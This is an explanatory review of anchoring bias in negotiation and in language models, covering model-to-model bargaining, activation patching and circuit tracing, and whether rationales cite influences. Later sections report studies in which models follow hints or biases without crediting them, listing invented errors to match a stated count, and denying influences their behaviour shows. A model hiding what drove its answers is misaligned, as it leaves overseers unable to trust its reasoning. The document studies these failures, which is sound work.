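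Galinsky gives an explanation based on selective accessibility in HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*. On that view, thinking about the opener's weaknesses would bring back to mind the facts that the first offer had pushed aside. A simpler possibility is that a buyer who has worked out the seller's minimum price no longer needs to guess it from the opening offer.

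Correlations between first offers and final prices are harder to interpret, because negotiators choose how to open. In *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026), people bargained as entrepreneurs and investors. Aggressive opening offers were associated with a lower chance of agreement, but a better share for the opener when the two sides did agree. People who open aggressively may also concede less later, which would improve their share even if the opening number had no effect on the other side. The same problem affects a study described by ESMT Berlin, in which final prices were closer to buyers' first offers than to sellers' asking prices. Buyers may offer more when they expect the seller to stand firm.

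### What an opening offer reveals

Suppose you are renting a flat and don't know the lowest rent the landlord would accept. A landlord who wouldn't accept less than $2,300 will not start by asking for $2,000, but one who would accept $1,800 might. If the landlord first asks for $2,750, you therefore have some reason to think the minimum is high, and raising your offer may be a sensible way to avoid losing the flat. The first request may also reflect what similar flats cost. This makes it an informative anchor, but a biased one, because the landlord wants you to overestimate the minimum.

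Making the first offer can also reveal information the opener would rather keep private. *When your anchor sinks your boat* examines how going first can be a disadvantage when one side knows more than the other. A seller who does not realise how much a buyer values something may open below what the buyer would have paid.

Randomly assigning high and low opening prices shows whether the opening price affects the final price, but not whether the buyer is making an error by responding to it. A buyer who thinks the seller chose the price can reasonably treat it as a clue to the seller's limits. The number stops being a clue only when the participant knows that it does not depend on the other side's limits. The dice and the social security digits meet this condition, but neither experiment was a negotiation between two parties.

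*Anchoring in simulated competitive market negotiation* describes a bargaining design that comes closer to using an irrelevant anchor. Each negotiator has a private list of the profits they would make from different deals. In most earlier studies, buyers' lists ran from the largest profit to the smallest, sellers' lists ran the other way, and buyers often did better. When the experimenter reversed both lists, the advantage switched to the sellers. The order of a person's own profits contains no information about the other side, so it should not have affected the deals. The study also recorded initial offers, which do contain such information.

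### Simulated negotiations between models

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models negotiate prices by text for 161 items from a dataset of online bargaining. Each model's prompt gave it a target price and a randomly generated personality. The buyer's prompt also allowed it to pay more if the item was really good or came with other perks.

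In the anchoring condition, the seller's prompt also explained the anchoring effect and instructed the seller to open above its target price. The seller chose how far above. Each pair of models negotiated over every item twice, which gave 322 negotiations per condition.

Takenami and colleagues converted each final price into a utility score for each side. The seller's score is 0 at a price 30% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's, and 1 at the seller's target. The table shows the average scores converted back into positions between the two targets, from 0% at the buyer's target to 100% at the seller's.

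| Model on both sides | Final price, no anchoring instruction | Final price, seller told to open high |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 41% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 | 69% | 97% |

All four differences were statistically significant. With the instruction in place, the GPT-4o buyer paid nearly the seller's full target price on average.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the opening price. The instruction to use anchoring "to gain an advantage" stayed in the seller's prompt for the whole negotiation, so it could also have made the seller bargain harder later. One published pair of GPT-4o negotiations, over a flat, suggests that it did. The seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. Without the instruction, the seller opened at $2,550 and the two sides settled on $2,150. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and they settled on $2,450. The final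 price was $300 higher with the instruction, although the opening price was only $200 higher.

The buyer made the same offers both times, $1,530 and then about $1,900. The seller's first concession was $250 without the instruction and $100 with it, and the price at which the buyer gave in also changed. The more expensive deal also included help on utilities and more flexible lease terms, which the utility score does not count. This is a single example, but it shows why a higher final price does not directly measure the buyer's susceptibility.

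*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) reports a test that fixed the seller's opening price for a camera at either $550 or $520. The higher opening generally led to a higher final price, and the average price was lower still when the buyer opened. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) includes the same test and also describes a buyer that offered $480, went down to $475 and $450, then returned to $480. People rarely reverse their offers like this, so if models do it often, an opening price could affect their deals differently from people's.

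### Satisfaction with a worse deal

After each negotiation, Takenami and colleagues gave both models a 16-question survey designed for people. The models rated the outcome, themselves, the process and their relationship with the other side on a seven-point scale. Sellers using GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 were more satisfied after anchoring, as expected from their higher prices. But buyers' satisfaction hardly fell, and GPT-4o buyers gave slightly higher ratings despite paying more. For example, their average rating of the process rose from 5.30 to 5.42.

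Takenami and colleagues suggest that buyers felt successful because they had talked the seller down from a high opening price, but their own example does not fit this explanation very well. The buyer of the flat got $400 off without the anchoring instruction and $300 off with it, yet rated the process higher in the second case. It lowered its rating of its own outcome from 5 to 4.

The ratings are also unstable. When the researchers showed GPT-4o the finished buyer dialogues and repeated the survey, the average rating for feelings about the self in the condition without anchoring rose from 5.16 to 5.97, far more than any change anchoring had produced. The repeated answers were consistent with one another, and GPT-4o buyers still gave slightly higher ratings after anchoring. But because the ratings shifted so much between the two surveys, it is hard to interpret a difference of a tenth of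 a point as a feeling about the deal. Human counterparts may react less favorably to anchoring. *Winning a battle but losing the war* warns that opening with an extreme offer can create negative attitudes and damage the negotiator's reputation.

### What the buyers wrote about the opening price

In all four complete dialogues about the flat that Takenami and colleagues published, the buyer responded to the opening price by citing its budget of $1,530. A buyer played by OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also asked what made the flat worth $2,850, and a GPT-4o buyer asked for features that would justify the initial price. Both had received a prompt that warned them about anchoring and suggested asking this question, so their mention of the opening price may only show that they followed the advice.

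No buyer said the opening price had led it to pay more. The GPT-4o buyer that accepted $2,450 cited the possible utilities and flexible lease. Another, which accepted $2,400 after the warning, said this was far from its target but cited the flat's benefits and the seller's efforts.

These messages are weak evidence about what the models could report, because the buyers wrote them to bargain, not to explain how they reached their prices. A buyer that admitted a high opening price had swayed it would encourage the seller to hold out for more, so a competent negotiator would not mention it. Takenami and colleagues report no reasoning traces, in which a buyer might have weighed the opening price without the seller seeing it.

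### Reasoning models as buyers

Two of the buyers were reasoning models, which generate a long reasoning trace before each reply. The table shows how much the anchoring instruction raised the final price, as a percentage of the distance between the two targets. In the last column, the buyer had received the warning.

| Buyer | Price rise without warning | Price rise with warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 22 |
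| o1 | 28 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 | 29 | 14 |
| QwQ | 18 | 0 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. Without a warning, QwQ was less prone to it, but o1's price rose as much as GPT-4o's. When warned, both reasoning models did significantly better than their non-reasoning counterparts. However, the warning included bargaining advice, such as making a counter-offer close to the buyer's ideal price, so the reasoning models may have been better at using the advice rather than at resisting the number.

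QwQ was developed from Qwen2.5, which makes that comparison fairer than the one between o1 and GPT-4o, but QwQ and Qwen2.5 still differ in their training as well as in how much they write before replying. Both reasoning models got lower prices than their counterparts even when the seller had no anchoring instruction, so some of their advantage is general bargaining skill.

### From simulated bargaining to real deals

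Simulations let researchers repeat a negotiation over the same item and change one thing, which is rarely possible with real deals. But simulated buyers can bargain very differently from people. In all four published dialogues about the flat, the buyer revealed its target price in its first reply to the opening offer, which would weaken a buyer's position whatever price the seller had asked. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people opened near the middle of the range of possible agreements, at about $230,000, while model buyers all opened at the seller's minimum of $225,000. Some model sellers revealed their minimum early, against instructions.

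Takenami and colleagues also wrote the buyer's prompt to keep failed negotiations rare. That gave them more final prices to compare, but it removed the main risk of a high opening offer, which in the startup experiment was ending with no deal. Their results therefore don't show that a person would gain by opening high.

The results are more relevant to deals that models negotiate themselves. Liang and Xu (*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026) note that Walmart already uses language-model agents to negotiate supplier contracts. They ran 9,840 negotiations between models over a quantity and a payment. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers kept an average of 70% of the gains with Alibaba's Qwen models and 40% with OpenAI's. A result from one company's models may therefore not apply to another's.

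Liang and Xu also varied which side made the first offer. The levels of patience assigned to each side in the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in how the gains were split that their design could explain. The first proposer, the models' capability and the type of buyer together accounted for the other 10%. The prompts included the payoff formulas and the probabilities of different levels of demand, so the models had less to learn from an opening offer than strangers haggling over a flat would.

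## What measurements inside models show about the anchor

The text that the model buyers wrote while bargaining is weak evidence of what influenced their prices. Researchers can instead examine the calculations a model performs before it answers. If altering the part that depends on the anchor changes the answer, the anchor affected the answer, regardless of what the model writes about it.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. Researchers can read and change the intermediate results, called activations, only in models they run themselves, so the work on anchoring has used small open models.

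### Activation patching

Activation patching tests which activations matter by copying them from one run of a model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris". If the prompt names the Colosseum instead, the answer changes. If copying one activation from the first run into the second brings back "Paris", that activation is probably important for producing the answer.

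Huang and colleagues used a version of this method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model from Meta. They ran each question in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the whole question, including the anchor, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent certain tokens, including the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question.
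3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back a saved activation for one token in one layer.

They then checked how far the restored activation moved the model's probabilities for the next token, where its numerical answer begins, back towards those of the clean run. To compare two sets of probabilities, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the sets are identical:

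score = divergence between clean and corrupted runs − divergence between clean and restored runs

For example, if the noise causes a divergence of 2.0, and restoring the anchor's activation in layer 5 reduces it to 0.5, that activation scores 1.5.

Huang and colleagues traced only ten questions, six with a comparison question and four with unrelated numbers. In the six with a comparison question, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" clearly mattered in the attention modules, but not clearly more than the subject of the final question. In the feed-forward modules, they mattered less than that subject. The unrelated numbers also had some effect, but less than the question's subject. In both kinds of question, the anchor tokens mattered mainly before the middle layers.

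The model's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" had almost no effect on its later estimate. This is some evidence against the idea that the model chose an answer and then gave a number to match it, which Tam suggested people may do when they are unsure.

### Whether the effect is shallow

Huang and colleagues call the anchoring effect shallow because the anchor tokens lose their importance by the middle layers. But by then, attention could already have copied information about the anchor to the end of the prompt, where the model generates its answer. Restoring the anchor's own activations after that point would change nothing, even if the copied information still affected the estimate. The researchers also averaged the results for tokens they had not singled out, which could have hidden a strong effect at the end of the prompt.

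The scores also don't isolate the effect of the anchor's value. Noise makes the number unreadable, so restoring it could help the model just by making the sentence intelligible again. Swapping a high anchor for a low one would be a better test, because both prompts would make sense. Zhang and Nanda recommend this kind of token replacement over adding noise. When they tried both methods on factual questions in an older model, GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the early-to-middle layers that was two to five times as high as the peak with replacement.

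A low score can also be misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that when an answer depends on two components together, restoring either one alone may do nothing. The anchor and the word "higher" might work together this way. If so, restoring the number while the word remained garbled would understate the number's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompt tested. Huang and colleagues chose their ten questions from those that had already shown anchoring, so we don't know whether the pattern would differ when an anchor doesn't shift the model's answer.

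### Multiple-choice questions with an irrelevant number

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, compared prompts that differed only in the anchor. They took 100 questions from a collection of human anchoring studies and gave each one nine possible answers, including the correct answer and both anchors. In one question, the correct answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. The prompt begins with a sentence that mentions a slot machine and contains one of the anchors. In the control prompt, a string of Xs replaces the number. The model replies with only the letter of an option.

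They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base version trained only to predict text and an instruction-tuned version trained further to follow requests. To measure anchoring, they averaged the nine answers, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the low anchor reduced this average by 14% of the range of options, and the high anchor raised it by 20%. With options from 15 to 49 days, those shifts would be about five days down and seven days up.

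Since the options run from the low anchor to the high one, these shifts give an anchoring index of about 0.34. The index was about 0.25 for the base Qwen model and below 0.1 for both Llama models.

The anchors' effect depended on the number of answer options. With nine options, both anchors moved the instruction-tuned Qwen model's answers in the expected direction on 66% of the questions. With two options, they did so on only 2%, and the high anchor lowered the average answer by 42% of the range. Perhaps the model treated an option that repeated the slot machine's number as a trap. The researchers traced a mechanism for multiple-choice tests, and it may work differently when a model writes its own estimate.

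### The logit difference

To trace the anchor's effect, Owusu and colleagues needed a single number that changes when the anchor becomes more attractive. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives each possible token a raw score called a logit. They subtracted the logit of the anchor's option from that of the correct option:

*m* = logit of correct option − logit of anchor's option

Suppose that, in the control prompt, the option for 27 days has a logit of 5 and the option for 49 days has a logit of 2. Then *m* is 3, and the model is about 20 (*e*³) times as likely to choose 27 as 49. If the slot machine shows 49 and the logits become 4.5 and 3.5, *m* falls to 1, and 27 is only about 2.7 times as likely as 49. The model would still usually choose 27, so a researcher who looked only at that choice might miss the anchor's effect.

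The anchored prompts lowered *m* on average in all four models, by amounts ranging from 0.12 for the low anchor in the base Llama model to 7.10 for the high anchor in the instruction-tuned Qwen model. Questions with larger drops also tended to show larger shifts in the average answer. For the high anchor, the correlation was about 0.75 in the base Llama model but only 0.18 in its instruction-tuned version, where *m* is a poor substitute for the overall effect.

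A simpler explanation for a fall in *m* is that the model could favour the anchor option just because it has already seen the number, which appears both in the slot-machine sentence and among the options. That would be closer to copying than to the wheel-of-fortune result, where the median estimate moved only part of the way to the number. Owusu and colleagues acknowledge that other measures, such as the total probability on the anchor's side of the range, might highlight different parts of the calculation.

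### Circuits and how well they transfer

A circuit is a set of components or connections that together produce a particular behaviour. Owusu and colleagues used a method called EAP-IG to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the change in *m*. A connection ranks highly if its activations differ between the two prompts and that difference affects *m*.

They then tested whether the highest-ranked connections accounted for the effect. They ran the control prompt and kept the circuit's activations, but replaced all the others with activations from the anchored prompt. The result is a faithfulness score:

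faithfulness = (*m* with the circuit kept − *m* with nothing kept) ÷ (*m* in the full control run − *m* with nothing kept)

In the invented example, *m* is 3 without the anchor and 1 with it. If keeping the circuit gives an *m* of 2.8, the score is (2.8 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1), or 0.9, so the circuit accounts for 90% of the anchor's effect on *m*. EAP-IG's scores, averaged over circuits of different sizes, were between 0.92 and 0.97. The best method for ranking whole components scored between 0.60 and 0.71, which suggests that the effect depends more on connections between components than on a few biased components.

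The table shows the scores for circuits containing the top 5% of connections. Random sets of the same size scored about 0. A score above 1 means that *m* overshot its control value.

| Model and anchor tested | Its own circuit | Circuit for the opposite anchor | Circuit from the other version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen instruction-tuned, low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
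| Llama base, low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama instruction-tuned, low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen base, high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen instruction-tuned, high | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama base, high | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama instruction-tuned, high | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

In the base models, a circuit found with one anchor, low or high, worked about as well for the other. Results in the instruction-tuned models were less clear, but about two-thirds of the connections in each model's low-anchor circuit were also in its high-anchor circuit. Owusu and colleagues conclude that low and high anchors act through shared pathways.

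Part of that similarity may come from the control prompts. Both anchored prompts contain a number where the control has Xs, so both circuits may include connections that respond to the presence of a number, whatever its value. Comparing the prompt containing 15 directly with the one containing 49 would remove this effect, since both contain a number.

Circuits transferred less well between the base and instruction-tuned versions, mainly when the circuits were small and the anchors were low. The base Qwen model's own circuit accounted for 92% of the low anchor's effect, while the instruction-tuned version's circuit accounted for 29%. The gap mostly closed with larger circuits, and the average score over all sizes was at least 0.90 in every case. Instruction tuning seems to change which connections matter most without replacing the whole mechanism.

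Some of the differences may also come from the ranking method. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuit found for the low anchor scored lower on low-anchor prompts than the circuit found for the high anchor, so the ranking evidently missed some important connections. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that EAP-IG circuits change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized EAP-IG circuits on other tasks and found that a faithfulness score favoured the worse circuit in 24.4% of pairs. The individual connections are therefore less certain than the finding that pathways are partly shared.

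The connections important to the effect were concentrated in the earlier layers in Llama, which fits what Huang and colleagues found, but in the middle and later layers in Qwen. So even if anchoring is shallow in Llama, it does not seem to be shallow in models generally.

### Measuring what the anchor contributes to an answer

Another approach removes parts of the prompt instead of changing activations. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo divides each prompt into four fields: the sentence that introduces the number, the comparison question, the final question and the number itself. The anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure from the study of voting power, is how much adding the number changes the log-probability of an answer, on average, over every combination of the other fields.

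This invented example shows how adding the number 65 changes the probability that the model answers "45%". The only other fields are a sentence about a wheel and a final question.

| Other fields in the prompt | Without 65 | With 65 | Ratio | Natural log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 2 | 0.69 |
| Wheel sentence | 1% | 4% | 4 | 1.39 |
| Final question | 2% | 4% | 2 | 0.69 |
| Both | 4% | 4% | 1 | 0 |

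The Banzhaf value is the average of the four logs, 0.69, which suggests that the anchor typically doubles the probability of "45%". But the anchor has no effect in the complete prompt, the only one a participant would normally see. Fragments of a prompt that make little sense on their own can dominate the average.

Valencia-Clavijo calculated this value for every answer from 0% to 100%, averaged the 101 results, and compared the averages for the high and low anchors. The six models ranged in size from GPT-Neo-125M (125 million parameters) to Llama-2-7B (seven billion). Each received five questions with the wheel-of-fortune anchors and the same five with less familiar pairs of anchors.

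The higher anchor raised the model's average estimate in 58 of the 60 tests, but the anchor's measured contribution fell in 17 of those 58 (not counting two changes that round to zero). This pattern was clearest in GPT-Neo-125M, whose estimates rose in all ten tests while the anchor's contribution fell in eight. By contrast, on a question about South American countries, Phi-2's estimate rose by only 1.5 percentage points, although the anchor's contribution nearly tripled.

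The two measures can disagree because they respond to different changes. Suppose a high anchor doubles the probability of each percentage answer, from 0% to 100%, perhaps by making the model more likely to reply with a percentage. The average contribution rises, but the estimate doesn't change because the answers' probabilities relative to each other are the same. If the anchor instead doubles the probability of high answers and halves that of low ones, the estimate rises while the average contribution may barely change. A falling contribution is therefore not evidence that the anchor had little influence on the estimate.

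Valencia-Clavijo also combines the two measures into a sensitivity score, on which GPT-Neo-125M ranks last at −1.95. The model's estimates still always moved in the expected direction, so its low score does not mean that it resists anchors. The significance tests behind the score also warrant caution because, as Valencia-Clavijo acknowledges, the 101 answers come from the same runs of the model and are not independent observations.

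*CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, used a related measure, the Shapley value, which weights combinations of prompt parts by their size. The researchers told a model that a friend had guessed that a hidden jar held 750 jellybeans, then offered four possible answers. The model chose 800, and the token "750" had the second-highest score of any part of the prompt. But a friend's guess is an informative anchor, so the model was not necessarily wrong to use it.

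### Whether a model could report the influence

None of these experiments asked the models how the anchor had affected them. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out conditions that a model's report of its own internal state must meet to count as introspection. Among other things, the report must be correct, changing the state must change the report, and the model must not simply infer the state from what it has already written.

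A model could easily fail this test even if it correctly says that the anchor influenced it. After choosing 49 days, it might reread the prompt, notice the slot machine's 49 and conclude that the number had influenced it. People may make a similar inference when they see that their estimate is high and assume the anchor raised it. Patching could help distinguish this kind of inference from a report based on the anchor's effect inside the model. Researchers could weaken that effect without changing the prompt, then ask the model how much the number had mattered. A report based on the internal effect should change, while one based only on the wording of the prompt might not.

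Experiments on other internal states suggest that a state can influence a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers gave models an artificial internal state associated with pain. It changed the models' behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it at the point where the models formed their answers. They could train a model to name the state without error. Without such training, the models did not report it more often than in matched control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. An anchor differs because it appears in the prompt, so a model can mention it without detecting anything about its own activations.

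The experiments on anchoring also required very short answers, usually a number or a single letter. A model that writes out its reasoning can carry the anchor forward in words, such as "somewhere near 49", through pathways that a one-letter answer doesn't use. Larger models may also differ, since unrelated numbers moved their estimates much less often in the SynAnchors tests.

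## Whether models' rationales cite the anchor

When a model replies with only a letter or a number, there is no reasoning to inspect, but researchers can search a reasoning model's trace for mentions of the anchor. Huang and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1 on the SynAnchors questions, using another language model to detect explicit mentions. Their count is the most direct evidence so far on whether models' rationales cite an anchor.

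R1's traces mentioned the anchor more often on questions that counted as anchored than on questions where R1 showed little anchoring. So R1 does not simply leave the anchor out of its traces when the anchor affects its estimate. Huang and colleagues take the difference as a sign that reasoning brings in other information, which dilutes the anchor's influence.

The mix of questions could produce the same difference. For R1, 25 of the 100 questions counted as anchored, of which 19 were comparison questions and six had unrelated numbers. The other 75 were 41 comparison questions and 34 with unrelated numbers. A model that has to judge whether avocado growers use more than 10.85 billion cubic metres of water can hardly avoid writing about that figure, but it can easily leave out an unrelated number in a remark about socks. Suppose the traces mention the anchor on 90% of comparison questions and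 20% of the others, whether or not it moves the estimate. Pooling the two kinds would then give mention rates of 73% for the anchored questions and 58% for the rest.

Failure to recall the correct answer could also cause both the mentions and the anchoring. If R1 can recall how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter, its rationale doesn't need to discuss any other number, and no other number is likely to change its answer. If it can't, the anchor is one of the few figures available to discuss, and is more likely to affect the answer.

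If reasoning dilutes the anchor, longer reasoning traces should go with weaker anchoring. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) recorded how many reasoning tokens models produced on a set of managerial decisions. Anchoring appeared in all seven models and did not reliably weaken as the traces grew longer. This is only weak evidence against dilution, because just five of the questions tested anchoring. Kraishan did not check whether the traces mentioned the anchor, so we don't know whether longer ones mentioned it less.

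### Why a mention is not a credit

Huang and colleagues do not publish the instructions they gave the judge, so it is also unclear how R1 used the anchor when it mentioned it. A model can write that the anchor moved its estimate, but it can also mention the anchor without crediting it with any influence, by repeating it while restating the question, dismissing it, or checking its own figure against it.

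The plausibility check is the hardest to classify. For example, a model working on the avocado question might multiply 10 million tonnes of fruit by 500 litres per kilogram and get 5 billion cubic metres. It then notes the 10.85 billion in the question, rejects 500 litres as too low, and recalculates with 800 to get 8 billion. With the low anchor of 3.65 billion, it might have kept the answer of 5 billion. The trace presents the answer as the result of a multiplication and mentions the anchor only in passing, even though the anchor determined when the model stopped revising.

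Researchers who study other influences on models differ in how they distinguish mentioning an influence from crediting it with affecting the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) study what they call "unverbalized bias". They show a model two versions of the same case that differ in one attribute, such as an applicant's religion, and examine the cases where the decision changes.

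1. The flips go in one direction reliably more often than in the other.
2. The model cites the attribute as a justification, in either of its two replies, in no more than a set share of the flipped cases. They set this share at 30%.

Dismissing an attribute as "not a factor" counts as citing it, but merely repeating it from the prompt does not. By this rule, "The wheel is random, so I ignored the 65" counts as citing the anchor, even though it denies the anchor's influence. The rule suits the researchers' purpose of finding influences that someone reading the traces would never suspect, because a dismissal alerts the reader to the possible influence.

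Their study did not measure anchoring, because the seven models made yes-or-no decisions about job candidates, loans and university places rather than numerical estimates. But one result shows how a model can change its decision without citing the cause. Adding a sentence about an applicant's minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals by 3.7 percentage points, and the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of replies, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern when rejecting the loan, but said that creditworthiness outweighed the same debts when approving it. An anchor could work in the same way, by changing how a model weighs facts that it then cites accurately.

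Other coding rules are stricter. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) counts a response only if it makes clear that the cue led to the final answer, so a bare mention or a dismissal scores "No". *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) labels the cue as acknowledged and used, mentioned but not used, or never mentioned. A response that only discusses the option the cue pointed to gets the third label. Numeric anchors require the same care, because a trace may contain "800" as a step in a calculation unrelated to an anchor of 800.

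*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can describe a model's reasoning faithfully without naming the hint that influenced it. A high anchor might, for example, make a model more likely to use the fact that avocado trees need heavy irrigation, much as selective accessibility suggests for people. The trace could then cite that fact accurately without mentioning the anchor. This is a fair defence of the trace, but it doesn't help someone who reads traces to detect anchors.

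### Rationales that change to fit a number

No published study appears to have coded models' rationales for whether they cite an irrelevant number as an influence on the estimate. Several closely related studies show that a supplied number can change the content of a rationale as well as the answer.

Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, had models review 98 health research papers and score them from 1 to 4, with or without a suggested score. In one check, they suggested each of the four scores in turn, and the final score matched the suggestion in 31.89% of cases. A model that ignored the suggestion would match it in 25% of cases, because one of the four suggestions would always equal its own score. Preiss and Yang conclude that the models used the suggestion as an anchor and did not simply copy it. The correlation of 0.32 between suggested and final scores is better evidence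 of influence than the match rate.

In Preiss and Yang's main comparison, the suggested score was the rounded average from human specialists. Among reviews that had scored a paper too low without the suggestion, the balance of sentences about strengths over sentences about weaknesses rose by a median of 0.125 where the suggestion corrected the score, compared with 0.022 where the score stayed too low. A review that gives a higher score should be more positive, so this is not in itself a fault. But a reader would find a favourable review supporting a favourable score, with no sign that either might have been different. Preiss and Yang coded the evidence and tone of the reviews, not whether they mentioned the suggested score. The specialists' score was also an informative anchor, not an irrelevant one.

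The rationale can also be false. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) told models that a passage contained a specific number of language errors, either two more or two fewer than it actually had. The models listed the errors and then gave the total. In four GPT and Claude models, the total moved by 82% to 94% of the difference between the two stated numbers. For one passage with four errors, GPT-4o listed one valid correction when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt said there were six errors, it listed the same correction and five unsupported ones, including four for nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks.

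A low number had the opposite effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors in another passage with no number in the prompt, but only two with a low one. Someone who saw only the shorter list could not tell that the model had left out nine items it would otherwise have reported. The models were told to find exactly the given number of errors, though, so they may just have been following instructions. The two Gemini models' counts hardly changed, but these models reported too few errors with every prompt.

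In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) separate changes in the answer from changes in the explanation. They showed models pairs of summaries with true labels, swapped labels, meaningless badges or no labels at all. Where the verdict stayed the same, they compared the explanations and measured how far the wording moved towards the false label. The same comparison would work for numbers, since an anchor might leave an estimate at 3,000 but change the reasons the model gives for it.

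The experiments in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* produced 185,271 usable replies to prompts that asked for a written rationale. These replies could provide a direct count of how often models' rationales cite the anchor, but the paper's main results concern the scores and the decisions to accept or reject. The prompt asked for the score before the rationale, so a model that followed this order wrote its rationale after the score was fixed.

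Those rationales would be hard to code because one could be partly right. When the researchers looked at GPT-4.1's probabilities for each possible score, adding the block of text with the earlier score changed them markedly, but changing that score within the tested range had comparatively little effect. A rationale such as "I marked this down because it previously received 1.7" would be right that the block mattered but probably wrong to attribute the lower mark to the specific value of 1.7.

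Some prompts also make a model almost certain to mention the anchor. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a version of the wheel-of-fortune question in which the model must reach its estimate by moving up or down from the number drawn, much as in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 instructions, and give a short explanation. A model that then writes "I started from 10 and moved up" has followed the instruction, so its explanation is no evidence of whether it would notice an influence it had not been told to allow.

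### How often models credit other kinds of help

Models usually don't credit what changed their answers, so we have less reason to expect them to credit anchors. Multiple-choice experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models often follow a hint and leave it out of their reasoning. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports the same for explanations given after the answer. A sentence attributing a wrong option to an outside judge raised the choice of that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but three of the four models credited the sentence in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

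In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave ten reasoning models 158 open questions in arithmetic, logic and common sense, with or without the correct answer in the prompt. Supplying the answer raised average accuracy from 28% to 85%, but the models explicitly cited it in only 19.75% of responses.

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 93.0% when it was given an answer, so the answer must have changed the outcome on at least 69.6% of the problems. R1 cited the answer on 12.0%. Even if every citation fell on a problem where the answer changed the outcome, R1 didn't cite it on at least roughly 83% of those problems.

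This is the model whose traces mentioned anchors in the SynAnchors count, but the two results do not conflict. Wu and colleagues required a phrase such as "according to the answer", so a looser mention scored zero. A correct answer is also the most informative anchor, and a model may have learned to write out a solution without mentioning the answer it was given, as a student would in an exam. The model has a different reason not to mention an irrelevant number, since citing a slot machine would make its estimate look foolish.

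Models can acknowledge an improper influence in some settings. When Bose named Asch's conformity experiment in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b stated the correct length of a line but then wrote that it was following the group's consensus instead. Anchoring is different because the model has no unanchored estimate in view to compare with the one it gives.

### Asking a model afterwards

A researcher can also ask a model directly what affected its answer. No study seems to have done this with a numerical anchor. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In that study, models had to choose between options, such as which of two groups of people to save, after a short cue in favour of one group. The cue might be a sentence stating the user's preference or a few examples of earlier choices.

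The researchers then asked the model whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence its decision and, if so, whether it had affected the choice. Another model sorted the replies by whether the first model said the cue had affected its choice, identified the cue but said it had no effect, or said there was no cue.

They focused on cues that backfired, meaning the model chose the favoured group less often than it did without the cue. In 78% of trials with significant backfires, the model identified the cue and wrote that it had no effect. DeepSeek was an exception. It had few backfires, but in 92% of those on the task about saving lives, it wrote that the cue had affected its choice.

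Blandfort and colleagues describe the disclaimers as inconsistent with the models' behaviour. That is true of the trials as a group, but many individual disclaimers may be correct. Suppose a model picks each group half the time without a cue, and a cue for group A lowers its choices of A from 50 to 35 in every 100 trials, so that it picks B 65 times. If the cue never pushed the model towards A, it changed only 15 of those 65 choices, and a model that denied any influence in all 65 would be right about 50 of them, or 77%. A shift of 15 points is typical of the life-saving task. Some of the students who denied that an identification number had affected their estimates may also have been right.

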